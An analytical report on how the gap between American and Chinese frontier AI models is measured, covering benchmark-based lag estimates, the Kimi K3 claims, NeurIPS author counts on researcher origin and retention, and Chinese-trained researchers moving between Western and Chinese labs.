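# The US Lead in Frontier AI, Competition with China, and Chinese Researchers at Western Labs

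## The gap between American and Chinese AI, and how it is measured

American companies have built the world's most capable general-purpose AI models since at least 2023, and Chinese companies have followed some months behind. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models. Analysts measure the gap, or lag, between them and the best models from elsewhere either in points on a test or in months.

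Washington and Beijing care a great deal about the size of this gap because both treat AI as a matter of national power. In the United States, the argument over regulating AI companies often comes down to how much time the lead would allow. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying the country is "only six to nine months ahead of China". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* having asked people in Washington how much lead would be enough and getting no clear answer from any of them.

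### The companies and the people

Three American companies lead: OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), and Google (Gemini). Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. China has technology giants (Alibaba with its Qwen models, Tencent, and TikTok's owner ByteDance) and a handful of start-ups. The start-ups most relevant here are DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models), and Zhipu (now called Z.ai, which makes the GLM models).

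DeepSeek made Chinese AI famous in January 2025, when it released a model that rivalled the best American ones and claimed to have trained it for about $6 million. Nvidia, the American chip company, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day. But the Chinese companies remain small. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, and the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Most of the Chinese companies also release their best models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, while the leading American companies keep theirs closed. Several of the measurements below therefore compare open models with closed ones and only indirectly compare China with America.

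The US and China draw on much the same pool of researchers. A common career path runs from a first degree at a Chinese university to a doctorate in the West and a job at a Western lab, and sometimes back to a post in China. According to 80,000 Hours, more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share of them stay in China to work. A first degree from a Chinese university doesn't establish someone's citizenship or ethnicity, let alone their loyalty. Researchers who move take with them tacit knowledge that papers omit, such as which training methods failed. That is one reason to consider the movement of researchers alongside the size of the gap.

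### Lags in months

The most thorough estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it calculates how much earlier the best American model had reached the score of that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. Since 2023 the gap has averaged seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. It was widest in 2024. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model passed it until May 2024.

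Measured this way, the lag grows by one day every day between Chinese releases, and then a single good release can cut it by months, which explains a lot of excited headlines. In the edition of Epoch's data that runs to December 2025, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, so the lag was about eight months and still growing. The scores are also imprecise. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 145.3 points, with a confidence interval of 139.8 to 153.2. At the bottom of that range it would be about as good as DeepSeek's R1 from January 2025, and at the top it would beat GPT-5.2, OpenAI's best model at the end of that year.

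Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged closed models by an average of four months, or 8 index points, since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three months and 7 points. Mozilla also arrived at four months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The four-month average is shorter than the seven-month average for China partly because it leaves out the long wait for a Chinese GPT-4. 80,000 Hours, comparing Chinese and American models across dozens of tests, still estimates a lag of six and a half months.

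The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In November 2025 CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model up to then. In May 2026 CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 impressed Silicon Valley when it came out in June. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) said it matched Claude Opus 4.8 at agentic work, in which a model carries out many-step tasks by itself. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it about level overall with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

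CAISI reaches such findings by placing every model on one scale, based on which tasks it solves and how hard they are. A rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points above it should succeed about ten times in eleven. CAISI is part of the US government, so readers may want to discount its findings somewhat, but outside estimates are similar.

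One of those comes from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and it covers only cyber skills, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Clark (2026) quotes its July results in *Import AI 465*. Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the matter. On a set of 70 narrow cyber tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which is 4.3 months older, and CAISI independently matched the same two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). AISI estimated the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The lag was somewhat longer on extended attacks against simulated networks.

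The cyber lag may have stopped shrinking since then. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, using Epoch's own cyber index. The two organisations use different sets of tests, so the comparison is loose.

### Percentages, and the Arena example

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, a yearly survey of the field, reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026. This figure comes from Arena, a website where visitors type in a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings much like those of chess players. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese model had 1,464.

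On a scale of this kind the difference between two ratings predicts how often one model wins. Here the difference is 39 points, and the expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56.

So users prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons, leaving ties aside, which is a real but modest lead. The 2.7% figure is 39 divided by 1,464, and it has no useful meaning because the zero on the rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the American lead would drop to 1.6% without changing any predicted votes.

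The 56% figure also doesn't show how many months the Chinese company would need to build a model as good as the American one. It reflects which answers people prefer when they can judge them in a minute, and on an everyday request two good models can look almost the same even if only one of them could finish a week's programming work.

Other percentages have similar trouble. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews.com report on figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, has the shortfall of Chinese models falling from 9% in May 2026 to 6% in June, after an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October the state-run newspaper behind China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had it at around 3%. A percentage like this can come out almost anywhere, depending on the choice of tests. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 in July show how far apart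 the answers can be. The comparison here is with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest American model in that evaluation on most of the tests:

| Test | Questions | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | GLM-5.2 behind by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | public | 98.6 | 99.5 | 1% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | public | 91.4 | 92.9 | 2% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | public | 75.3 | 89.6 | 16% |
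| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | private | 41.7 | 80.1 | 48% |

The same pair of models can be 1% or 48% apart, depending on how the gap is measured. Part of the reason is that scores can't exceed 100, so two models that get nearly everything right will score about the same even if one is more capable. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a private test that CAISI wrote itself.

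As that pattern suggests, Chinese companies probably train towards the public tests, but so do other labs. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, such subtle tuning is standard practice at a remarkable number of labs, many of which buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on. It also judges GLM-5.3 likely to be narrower than its American rivals, which would hurt it on tests its makers hadn't seen.

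A change to the composite index that Artificial Analysis uses to rank models supports the same conclusion. In October 2026 the firm rebuilt the index so that 60% of it rests on tests with private questions or withheld answers (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The gap between the best closed and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12, though the models had not become worse. The firm replaced several tests at the same time, so keeping questions and answers private can't explain the whole increase.

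### Kimi K3

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 brought the boldest claims so far that China had caught up. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* counts K3 ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of these three competitors had been out for 49 days and the newest for 7. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks". K3 also cost less than Fable 5, at $0.95 for an average task against $2.75, and ranked above both Fable 5 and Sol on Arena's list for building web pages.

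There are good reasons to doubt the results on those 35 benchmarks. They came from Moonshot itself, which ran K3 at maximum effort throughout. thezvi's *On Kimi K3* points out that this typically means far more computation per question than in similar tests of Fable or Sol. It also puts K3 at least four months behind the closed frontier, with a median guess of six.

The best independent evidence covers cyber skills only. In July, UK AISI and CAISI tested K3 on two tasks for their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The first was to write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32% on a scale that gives credit for partial progress, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But the most serious result is the ability to run any code on the target machine, which K3 achieved for none of the 41 flaws and the strongest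 American models achieved for 20 on average.

The second task was to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11 and the strongest American models to step 28.5. The later steps need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed notes, so reaching step 17 is less than half of the work. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. The institutes called the results preliminary because K3's overall cyber rating rested on a single benchmark. They had also switched off some safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability.

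The gap was therefore longer than "a matter of weeks", at least for cyber work. For web design and much routine programming, K3 was close to the best American models when it was released, and a company choosing a model for those jobs in July had good reason to consider it. The claim that China had caught up generalized from the areas where K3 was strongest.

The Chinese companies have done badly in the months since. Moonshot launched an improved version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on October 23, and four days later it scored 46 on Artificial Analysis's rebuilt index, against 58 for the leader, Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported that by late November the scores were 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 65 for Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2. The article also suggests that the gap could grow to nine months, but part of the support for this projection is weak, because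 the article treats Epoch's six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in general intelligence when Epoch measured only cyber skills.

A Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, gives more direct evidence of a slowdown. According to unnamed people familiar with the companies, Z.ai missed its planned November release of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at stopping others from training on their models' answers. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which is built on an older and smaller model. Moonshot's Kimi K4 might slip to the middle of 2027 because of a US rule of November 19 that restricts Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres. None of this measures the gap, and companies miss release dates for many reasons.

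### Models that nobody outside has seen

All of these comparisons depend on models that outsiders can test, and usually on their release dates. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that release dates understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while there is some evidence that Chinese companies rush theirs out. It adds two months to Epoch's seven to allow for this, as a personal estimate. Politics can also delay releases. Axios reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and models held up in this way don't count on a timeline of public releases.

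The error could also run in the other direction. A Chinese company may have a better model in-house than any it has released, and outsiders would have no way to know. Comparisons of only open-weight models also miss closed Chinese models, such as Alibaba's large Qwen 4. Tom's Hardware reports that users didn't think much of Qwen 4, so for now the omission probably matters little. On balance, the understatement looks like the larger error, though two months is a guess.

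### Two gaps

There is also a gap between the few leading labs and everyone else, including other Western labs. In Epoch's data for the spring of 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 132.7 and Mistral Medium 3, from the leading French lab, scored 134.9. Both were below the model DeepSeek released in March, which scored 136.5. In November 2026, Thinking Machines Lab, a young American company, released a small open model that only matched one Alibaba had released months earlier, going by the scores in Tom's Hardware.

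Even a very large company can fall behind for a while. When Artificial Analysis published its new index on October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, and Google's best model scored 50, closer to Moonshot's best than to Anthropic's. The next day Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 and took first place, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Few companies could catch up that way, and the obvious difference is computing power. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on it as the Chinese start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). That article groups Chinese companies with makers of open models as firms that are short of compute and have to compete in other ways.

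State attention is the money, orders, restrictions, secrecy or protection that a government applies to AI as a matter of national power. It can change the gap between American and Chinese AI without changing the gap between leading labs and smaller ones. A ban on selling chips to China, for example, widens the first gap but doesn't change the position of a small lab in Paris or San Francisco. If a government pressed the leading labs to stop publishing their research, small Western labs would lose out along with the Chinese ones.

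Either gap depends on how fast each side advances by itself and on how much the follower gains from the leader's progress. This gain, called spillover, comes from published research, people who change jobs, copied outputs and theft. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the think tank IFP. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, a sixteenfold computing advantage should give American labs a lead of about 13 months. IFP estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months by training on American models' answers, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes. There is little evidence for the 6.5-month figure, and the ChinaTalk article suggests that spillover as a whole has a larger effect. If the estimate is even roughly right, training on those answers has removed about half of the lead that America's computing power should give it, and slower progress at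 American labs would also leave Chinese labs with less to learn from.

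## Where the authors at NeurIPS come from and where they work

Most attempts to count the world's best AI researchers start from the author list of NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, because nobody keeps a register of them. NeurIPS is a leading annual machine learning conference. In September 2026, one of these counts led to headlines that China had overtaken the United States in AI talent. The shares in those headlines were right, but the conference had grown so much that the number of authors working in America roughly doubled while the American share fell.

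### How the count works

The main series is the Global AI Talent Tracker. MacroPolo, a think tank at the Paulson Institute, published editions on the 2019 and 2022 conferences. According to the Paulson Institute's *New report assesses the global balance and flow of top AI talent*, the team recorded where each author earned a first degree and went to graduate school, and who employed them at the time. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the series at Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their edition on the 2025 conference, *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, came out in September 2026.

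MacroPolo drew accepted papers at random and looked up every author on LinkedIn, personal websites and similar sources. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports samples of 175 papers with 675 authors for 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors for 2022, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. A random sample of 867 unconnected people would have a margin of about 3 points. But co-authors often work in the same place, so it is safer to treat the 2022 sample as 186 independent draws, which gives a margin of about 7 points (0.98/√186 ≈ 0.07).

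Ma and Yang gave up random sampling for a much larger sample. Researchers enter their own career histories on OpenReview, the platform they use to submit papers to NeurIPS. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Ma and Yang used AI coding tools to process these histories and that people checked the results. They could trace a full career, from first degree to current employer, for 10,280 of the 25,677 authors in 2025. For 2022, they could do so for 3,153 of 9,617, according to the Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*.

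Every edition treats the country of a researcher's first degree as the country of origin. Kaiming He, who took his first degree at Tsinghua University in Beijing and now teaches at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is therefore a Chinese-origin researcher working in the US. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li counts as American because she took her first degree at Princeton, though she grew up in Sichuan, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026). MacroPolo counts Hong Kong as part of China, and counts someone at Tencent's American office as working in the US.

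### The results for 2025

China's share of NeurIPS authors rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, while the American share fell from 46% to 34%. Every other place had a much smaller share, including Europe without Britain at 7% and South Korea at 5%, according to the South Korean newspaper 세계일보 (Segye Ilbo). In 2025, 57% of authors had first degrees from Chinese universities, up from 46% in 2022, and 13% had first degrees from American universities, down from 20%.

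More of the Chinese-origin authors also stayed in China. A country's retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from that country who work there. China's rose from 57% to 69%, above Europe's 60% but below South Korea's 77% and America's 89%. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the rise to better job prospects in China's AI industry and tighter American visa rules. In an interview reported in InfoCom's *Η Κίνα ξεπερνά τις ΗΠΑ στην απασχόληση κορυφαίων ερευνητών AI* (2026), Ma added that pay in China has come fairly close to Silicon Valley levels. The Tracker records where people are but not why, so it can't separate these causes.

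Of the 5,903 authors in the 2025 sample with first degrees from China, 68.7% worked there. If that share had stayed at its 2022 level of 56.6%, about 3,340 of them would have worked in China. Together with the 118 authors from elsewhere who worked in China, they would have made up about 34% of the sample, and the United States would still have been narrowly ahead. So roughly half of China's gain since 2022 came from growth in the number of authors with Chinese first degrees, and half from a larger share of them staying in China.

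The United States also remains by far the biggest net gainer of researchers. The 2025 sample includes 2,300 people who work in the United States and took their first degree elsewhere, and 155 who took their first degree in the United States and work elsewhere, a net gain of 2,145. For China, 118 people came in and 1,847 left, a net loss of 1,729. Both figures are running totals for one group of authors, some of whom may have moved 15 years ago, so they don't show which way people were moving in 2025.

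The 30 to 1 ratio in Carnegie's summary, which compares Chinese-origin researchers in the US with American-origin researchers in China, has a similar problem. The ratio was 46 to 1 in 2022, when the sample had about 460 Chinese-origin researchers in the US. That implies about ten American-origin researchers in China, so a few more or fewer could change the ratio a lot. The larger 2025 sample had about 40. And since the first degree determines origin, a Chinese citizen who went to college in the US and then returned home counts as an American who moved to China.

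According to the Hindustan Times, 97% of the authors working in China took their first degree there. Authors working in the United States were more mixed. Jagran's *AI टैलेंट की जंग* reports that, among 3,514 of them, the largest group, 35.7%, had a first degree from China, while 34.5% had one from the United States and 8.1% from India.

### Falling shares, rising numbers

A share can fall while the number behind it rises, and at NeurIPS that happened on a large scale. The conference had 2.7 times as many authors in 2025 as in 2022. To estimate how many of them worked in the United States, one can scale the sample up to the whole conference:

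3,514 × 25,677 / 10,280 ≈ 8,800.

The same calculation for 2022 gives about 4,500. These estimates assume that the authors whose careers Ma and Yang could trace are representative of the rest.

| Estimated number of authors | 2022 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the US | 4,500 | 8,800 | 2.0 times |
| Working in China | 2,600 | 10,400 | 4.0 times |
| Chinese-origin, working in the US | 1,400 | 3,100 | 2.2 times |
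| Chinese-origin, working in China | 2,500 | 10,100 | 4.0 times |

The number of Chinese-origin authors working in America more than doubled, accounting for about 40% of the increase in American-based authors. Their share of all American-based authors rose by four percentage points. The proportion of Chinese-origin authors who work in America fell from 32% to 21%, because the total number of authors with Chinese first degrees more than tripled.

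If the worry is that American labs will run short of good researchers, the relevant figure is the number working in America, which went up. The fourfold increase in China matters more for judging China's ability to do its own research. The American share alone is not a very good measure of either.

Part of the growth in these numbers comes from longer author lists. NeurIPS accepted 2,671 papers in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025, a 2.2-fold increase, while the number of authors grew 2.7-fold. Counting each person once, there were 3.6 authors per paper in 2022 and 4.4 in 2025. Every author on a paper counts equally, so the doubling of the American-based group probably overstates the growth in research.

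### Why the figures for 2022 differ

Anyone who compares the editions will find two sets of results for the same conference. In MacroPolo's edition, 42% of the 2022 authors worked in the United States. In Carnegie's it is 46%. Chinese-origin researchers made up 38% of those working at American organisations in the old edition, as KrASIA reports, but only about 32% in the new one. (Carnegie's figures give about 464 Chinese-origin people out of 1,463 working in the US.)

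Sampling error can explain both differences. The first is 4 points, within the 7-point margin of error. The second is 6 points, and its margin is wider than 7 because it concerns only the roughly 360 people in the old sample who worked in the United States. Ma and Yang's sample includes only people with complete profiles, which could also contribute to the differences. The editions nearly agree on the origin of all authors. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) puts the share with Chinese first degrees at 47%, and the new edition puts it at 46%. The share with American first degrees is 18% in the old edition, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI-led US Falls Behind China in Talent Competition*, and 20% in the new one.

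In Carnegie's figures, the Chinese-origin share of American-based researchers rose from 32% in 2022 to 36% in 2025. Because of the discrepancy between the editions, comparing MacroPolo's 38% for 2022 with Carnegie's 36% for 2025 would suggest a decline. Carnegie's two figures are the better comparison because Ma and Yang selected both samples in the same way.

### The hundred researchers who were in America in 2019

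The Tracker compares different groups of authors from one edition to the next, so it can't show whether particular people left. Matt Sheehan, who co-wrote the first Tracker, and Sophie Zhuang followed particular people in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025). The first Tracker's sample of 675 authors included 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 were in other countries.

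Few had left, even though those six years brought long visa delays, a pandemic and a series of prosecutions of Chinese researchers, many of which collapsed. Sheehan and Zhuang note that around 90% of Chinese students who came for doctorates have historically stayed for the long term, so the result is close to the old pattern. If these 100 people were a random sample of a larger group, the share of that group who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 93%.

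Of the 87 researchers, 41 work for American companies, 40 are professors at American universities, and six are finishing doctorates or hold postdoctoral posts. More than half of those in companies are at the seven largest technology firms, which include Google, Meta and Nvidia. Because Sheehan and Zhuang searched for the people themselves, their results include researchers who joined a secretive lab and stopped publishing, whom a count of conference papers would miss.

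The ten returnees are a small group, but they have done well in China. Two founded companies, two took leading positions at technology giants, and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot, one of the few Chinese companies that compete near the frontier. His case is a reason not to judge the effect of returns by the number of people alone, though it doesn't show how much of Moonshot's success came from what he had learned in America.

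The 87% retention rate is compatible with only 21% of Chinese-origin authors now working in the United States, because the two figures concern different decisions. Sheehan and Zhuang measured whether people already in America left, while the 21% mostly reflects whether people in China came, and a growing proportion don't. The share of Chinese-origin authors at American institutions fell from 56% at the 2019 conference to 32% in 2022 and 21% in 2025. The 2019 figure comes from the old, smaller sample, but the drop is well outside its margin of error.

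Because so few researchers leave, the number in America can keep growing even with modest arrivals. If 87 of 100 researchers remain after six years, 14 newcomers are enough to make the group larger. A slowdown in arrivals would therefore take years to show up in the total. Sheehan and Zhuang call their evidence of fewer arrivals limited, and they mean fewer per Chinese graduate in the field. The estimated number of Chinese-origin authors in America rose by about 1,700 in three years, but this increase doesn't measure recent arrivals, because some of them had surely been in the country for years before their first NeurIPS paper.

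The effects of the most recent American restrictions may not show up in any of these figures yet. Outside experts cited in EdexLive's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* caution that many of the people in the 2025 sample decided to study or work in the US before the latest visa limits and cuts in research funding. Six years may also be too short to catch everyone who will return. Tech Buzz China and China Research Collective's *China AI Atlas*, a small project still in its test version, uses OpenReview profiles to follow people by the year of their doctorate and finds that those who return to China tend to do so seven to ten years later. If that holds up, some of the 87 will still leave.

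### The Economist's count

The Economist made a separate count from a sample of more than 4,000 authors at the 2025 conference. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu* and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* report the main results, which look similar to Carnegie's.

| 2025 conference | Carnegie | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 57% | 51% |
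| First degree from the US | 13% | 12% |
| Working in China | 41% | 37% |
| China's retention rate | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese-origin share of researchers working in the US | 36% | 35% |

The two counts differ most on first degrees from China, by 6 points. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a difference that large in samples of 4,000 and 10,000 people, even allowing for co-authors who work together. More likely, the two counts include somewhat different kinds of people. It is sensible to allow for an error of about 6 points in any single Tracker figure.

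For the long-run trend, The Economist puts the share of authors with Chinese first degrees at 29% in 2019, which matches MacroPolo's figure. It puts China's retention rate that year at 30%, lower than the 37% in the first Tracker, so the rise it reports is steeper. It also reports that the rate of return from abroad rose from 12% to 28%.

That 28% looks much higher than the ten in 100 that Sheehan and Zhuang found, but they followed people who were in America in 2019 over six years, while The Economist looked at people who had a paper at NeurIPS in 2025. A Chinese-origin researcher who returned to a professorship in Shanghai is likely to be in The Economist's group, while one who stayed in California and joined a company that publishes little is not. This method will therefore tend to exaggerate how many return.

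The Economist also projected that by 2028 twice as many AI experts could work in China as in the United States. This is consistent with the trend in Carnegie's figures, which show 0.6 authors working in China for every one working in the United States in 2022, and 1.2 in 2025. If the growth of those three years repeated, the ratio would reach about 2.4 in 2028, but the number of authors working in China would have to quadruple again, to about 42,000, which is more than the whole conference had in 2025. The projection is therefore best read as a description of recent growth.

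### How good a measure is it?

Carnegie's sample includes only the 40% of authors who keep a full career history on OpenReview. If authors working in China are more likely to do so than those working in the United States, the sample exaggerates China's share. The sample has 4,174 people working in China and 3,514 in the United States, so the true numbers would be equal if China-based authors were 19% more likely to have a complete profile (say, 44% of them against 37% of US-based authors). It is therefore less certain that China has moved ahead than that it has gained a great deal of ground. China was 19 points behind in 2022, and no plausible difference in how people fill in their profiles would account for all of the change since then.

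Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) avoided the profile problem by ignoring careers and looking only at the institutions named on every paper accepted at the 2025 conference. Chinese and American institutions accounted for a large part of the authorships, and Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco stood out as hubs. These results support the general picture of two dominant countries, but they can't show where anyone studied.

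Many of the people in the count are students. Sheehan and Zhuang describe the 2019 figures as covering people who were "studying or working" at American institutions, and Carnegie used the same method. Digital Science, a research data company, estimates that 47% of China's top AI researchers are still students, compared with 30% in Western countries, VnEconomy reports. A doctoral student in Beijing counts towards China's retention rate but may take a job in California after graduating, and a Chinese student at Stanford counts as working in America but may go home. The figures for where researchers "work" therefore include many people who haven't yet decided where to work after they graduate. More of them are in China, so the Chinese share is less settled than the American one.

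Carnegie compares NeurIPS authors to the Navy SEALs, but their number grew from 9,617 in 2022 to 25,677 in 2025, and the standard may have slipped. The acceptance rate, which went from 22% in 2019 to 26% in 2022, doesn't settle this, because a conference can accept a constant fraction of papers and still become easier to get into if the average submission gets weaker. Alternatively, the field may have many more good researchers than it did before ChatGPT.

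China tends to do better in broader counts of AI researchers. 凤凰网 cites Digital Science's totals of 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. Among NeurIPS authors, the ratio is 1.2 to 1. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers accounted for only about 9% of the most elite work in papers from the 2018 conference, a much smaller share than in the tier below. In 2022, researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, about the top 2%, still worked mainly in the United States, which MacroPolo called "far and away the leading destination" for them. If NeurIPS has become less selective, China's share would have grown somewhat even if nobody had changed their plans. Applying the same method to recent oral presentations would be a useful check, because that group has been diluted less.

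Closed labs publish little. In 2022 Google was the top institution at NeurIPS, and Microsoft and Meta were also in the top ten. In 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua held the first two places, Google was seventh, and no other company made the top ten, according to 세계일보. Google presumably still has many excellent researchers. A company can fall in the ranking because universities grew faster or because it became more careful about what it lets its staff publish, and it is impossible to tell which from the ranking alone. Ma and Yang acknowledge that their sample has too many academics and too few people from industry. They say this affects the direction of the trend for Europe but not for the United States or China, the Hindustan Times reports.

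They may be right about the direction, but the people missing from the counts matter a lot for the gap between models. Qian warns against mistaking resources for capabilities when judging China's progress, and a stock of researchers is a resource. The balance of authors shifted about 26 points towards China between 2022 and 2025, yet Chinese models still trailed American ones by months. One likely reason is computing power. Another is that researchers who train the best models at OpenAI or Anthropic may not have published a paper in years, so a count of conference authors leaves them out.

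## Chinese researchers at American labs, and the team that built DeepSeek

Most of what outsiders know about the origins of researchers at the leading American labs comes from a leaked list, a memo and the names of contributors to two OpenAI models. The evidence on DeepSeek is better, because the company lists authors on its papers. More than half of the DeepSeek authors whose careers outsiders could trace appear never to have worked or studied outside China.

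### Staff lists

In June 2025 Meta announced a "superintelligence" lab to build AI more capable than the human brain. According to The Economist, a leaked list described half of the lab's researchers as from China. *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*, by Metz and Tan of the New York Times, cites a memo about the first 11 researchers whom Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, named to the lab. All 11 were immigrants, and seven were born in China.

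The two shares, 50% and 64%, are compatible, since one person changes the share in a group of 11 by nine points. But both describe a single team at its launch, when Zuckerberg was offering some recruits $100 million, so the 50% doesn't represent Meta as a whole, let alone American labs in general. Neither share measures citizenship, and it isn't clear who classified people on the leaked list as "from China", or how.

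The figures for OpenAI are lower. The Economist examined 483 contributors to GPT-5 and found that 15%, about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. MacroPolo (2023) counted 32 Chinese contributors to GPT-4, nearly a fifth of the core team. It defined Chinese contributors as people who went to college in China or whom local media identified as Chinese, and excluded people of Chinese ancestry born elsewhere.

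The figures of almost 20% for GPT-4 and 15% for GPT-5 use different definitions, so they don't establish a decline. Only 11 of the 32 Chinese contributors to GPT-4 took their first degree in China, and the other 21 took theirs in the United States. If 32 people were nearly a fifth of the core team, it had roughly 165 members, and those 11 made up about 7% of it. The share of people with Chinese degrees may therefore have doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, though this comparison is also inexact because The Economist counted graduate degrees as well as first degrees.

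The 15% figure is probably too low for researchers. The 483 contributors include marketing, design and leadership staff, who are less likely to have studied in China. The count also misses anyone who grew up in China but earned all their degrees in America, and the GPT-4 figures suggest that this group could be large. Among NeurIPS authors at American institutions, about 35% have a Chinese first degree. The true share for OpenAI's researchers may lie between 15% and 35%, but nobody outside the company can say where. A contributor list also counts someone who devised a training method the same as someone who worked on the launch.

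### Researchers who went to Chinese companies

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, finished his first degree at Tsinghua in 2015 and was the lead author of widely cited papers while at Carnegie Mellon. He also did research at Google Brain and Meta, according to The Business Times' *归国者* ("The Returnees"). Sheehan and Zhuang report that he started Moonshot in 2023 and that it had raised more than a billion dollars by December 2025.

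Wu Yonghui was a vice-president of research at Google, where he helped develop Gemini. He joined ByteDance in 2025 and now heads research in its AI division. Yao Shunyu, whom The Business Times calls Vinces Yao, led several projects on AI agents at OpenAI and is now chief AI scientist at Tencent. Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for Gemini, joined Alibaba in January 2026. According to The Business Times, members of this group typically attend college in China, earn a doctorate in the West, work for some years at a large international company, and then move back.

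The four researchers differed in what they could bring with them. Wu, Yao and Zhou had worked at companies training frontier models, so they presumably knew a good deal that Google and OpenAI had never published. Yang's best-known American work appeared in papers anyone could read. None of these reports alleges that any of the four took confidential material, and people in every industry take their experience to new jobs.

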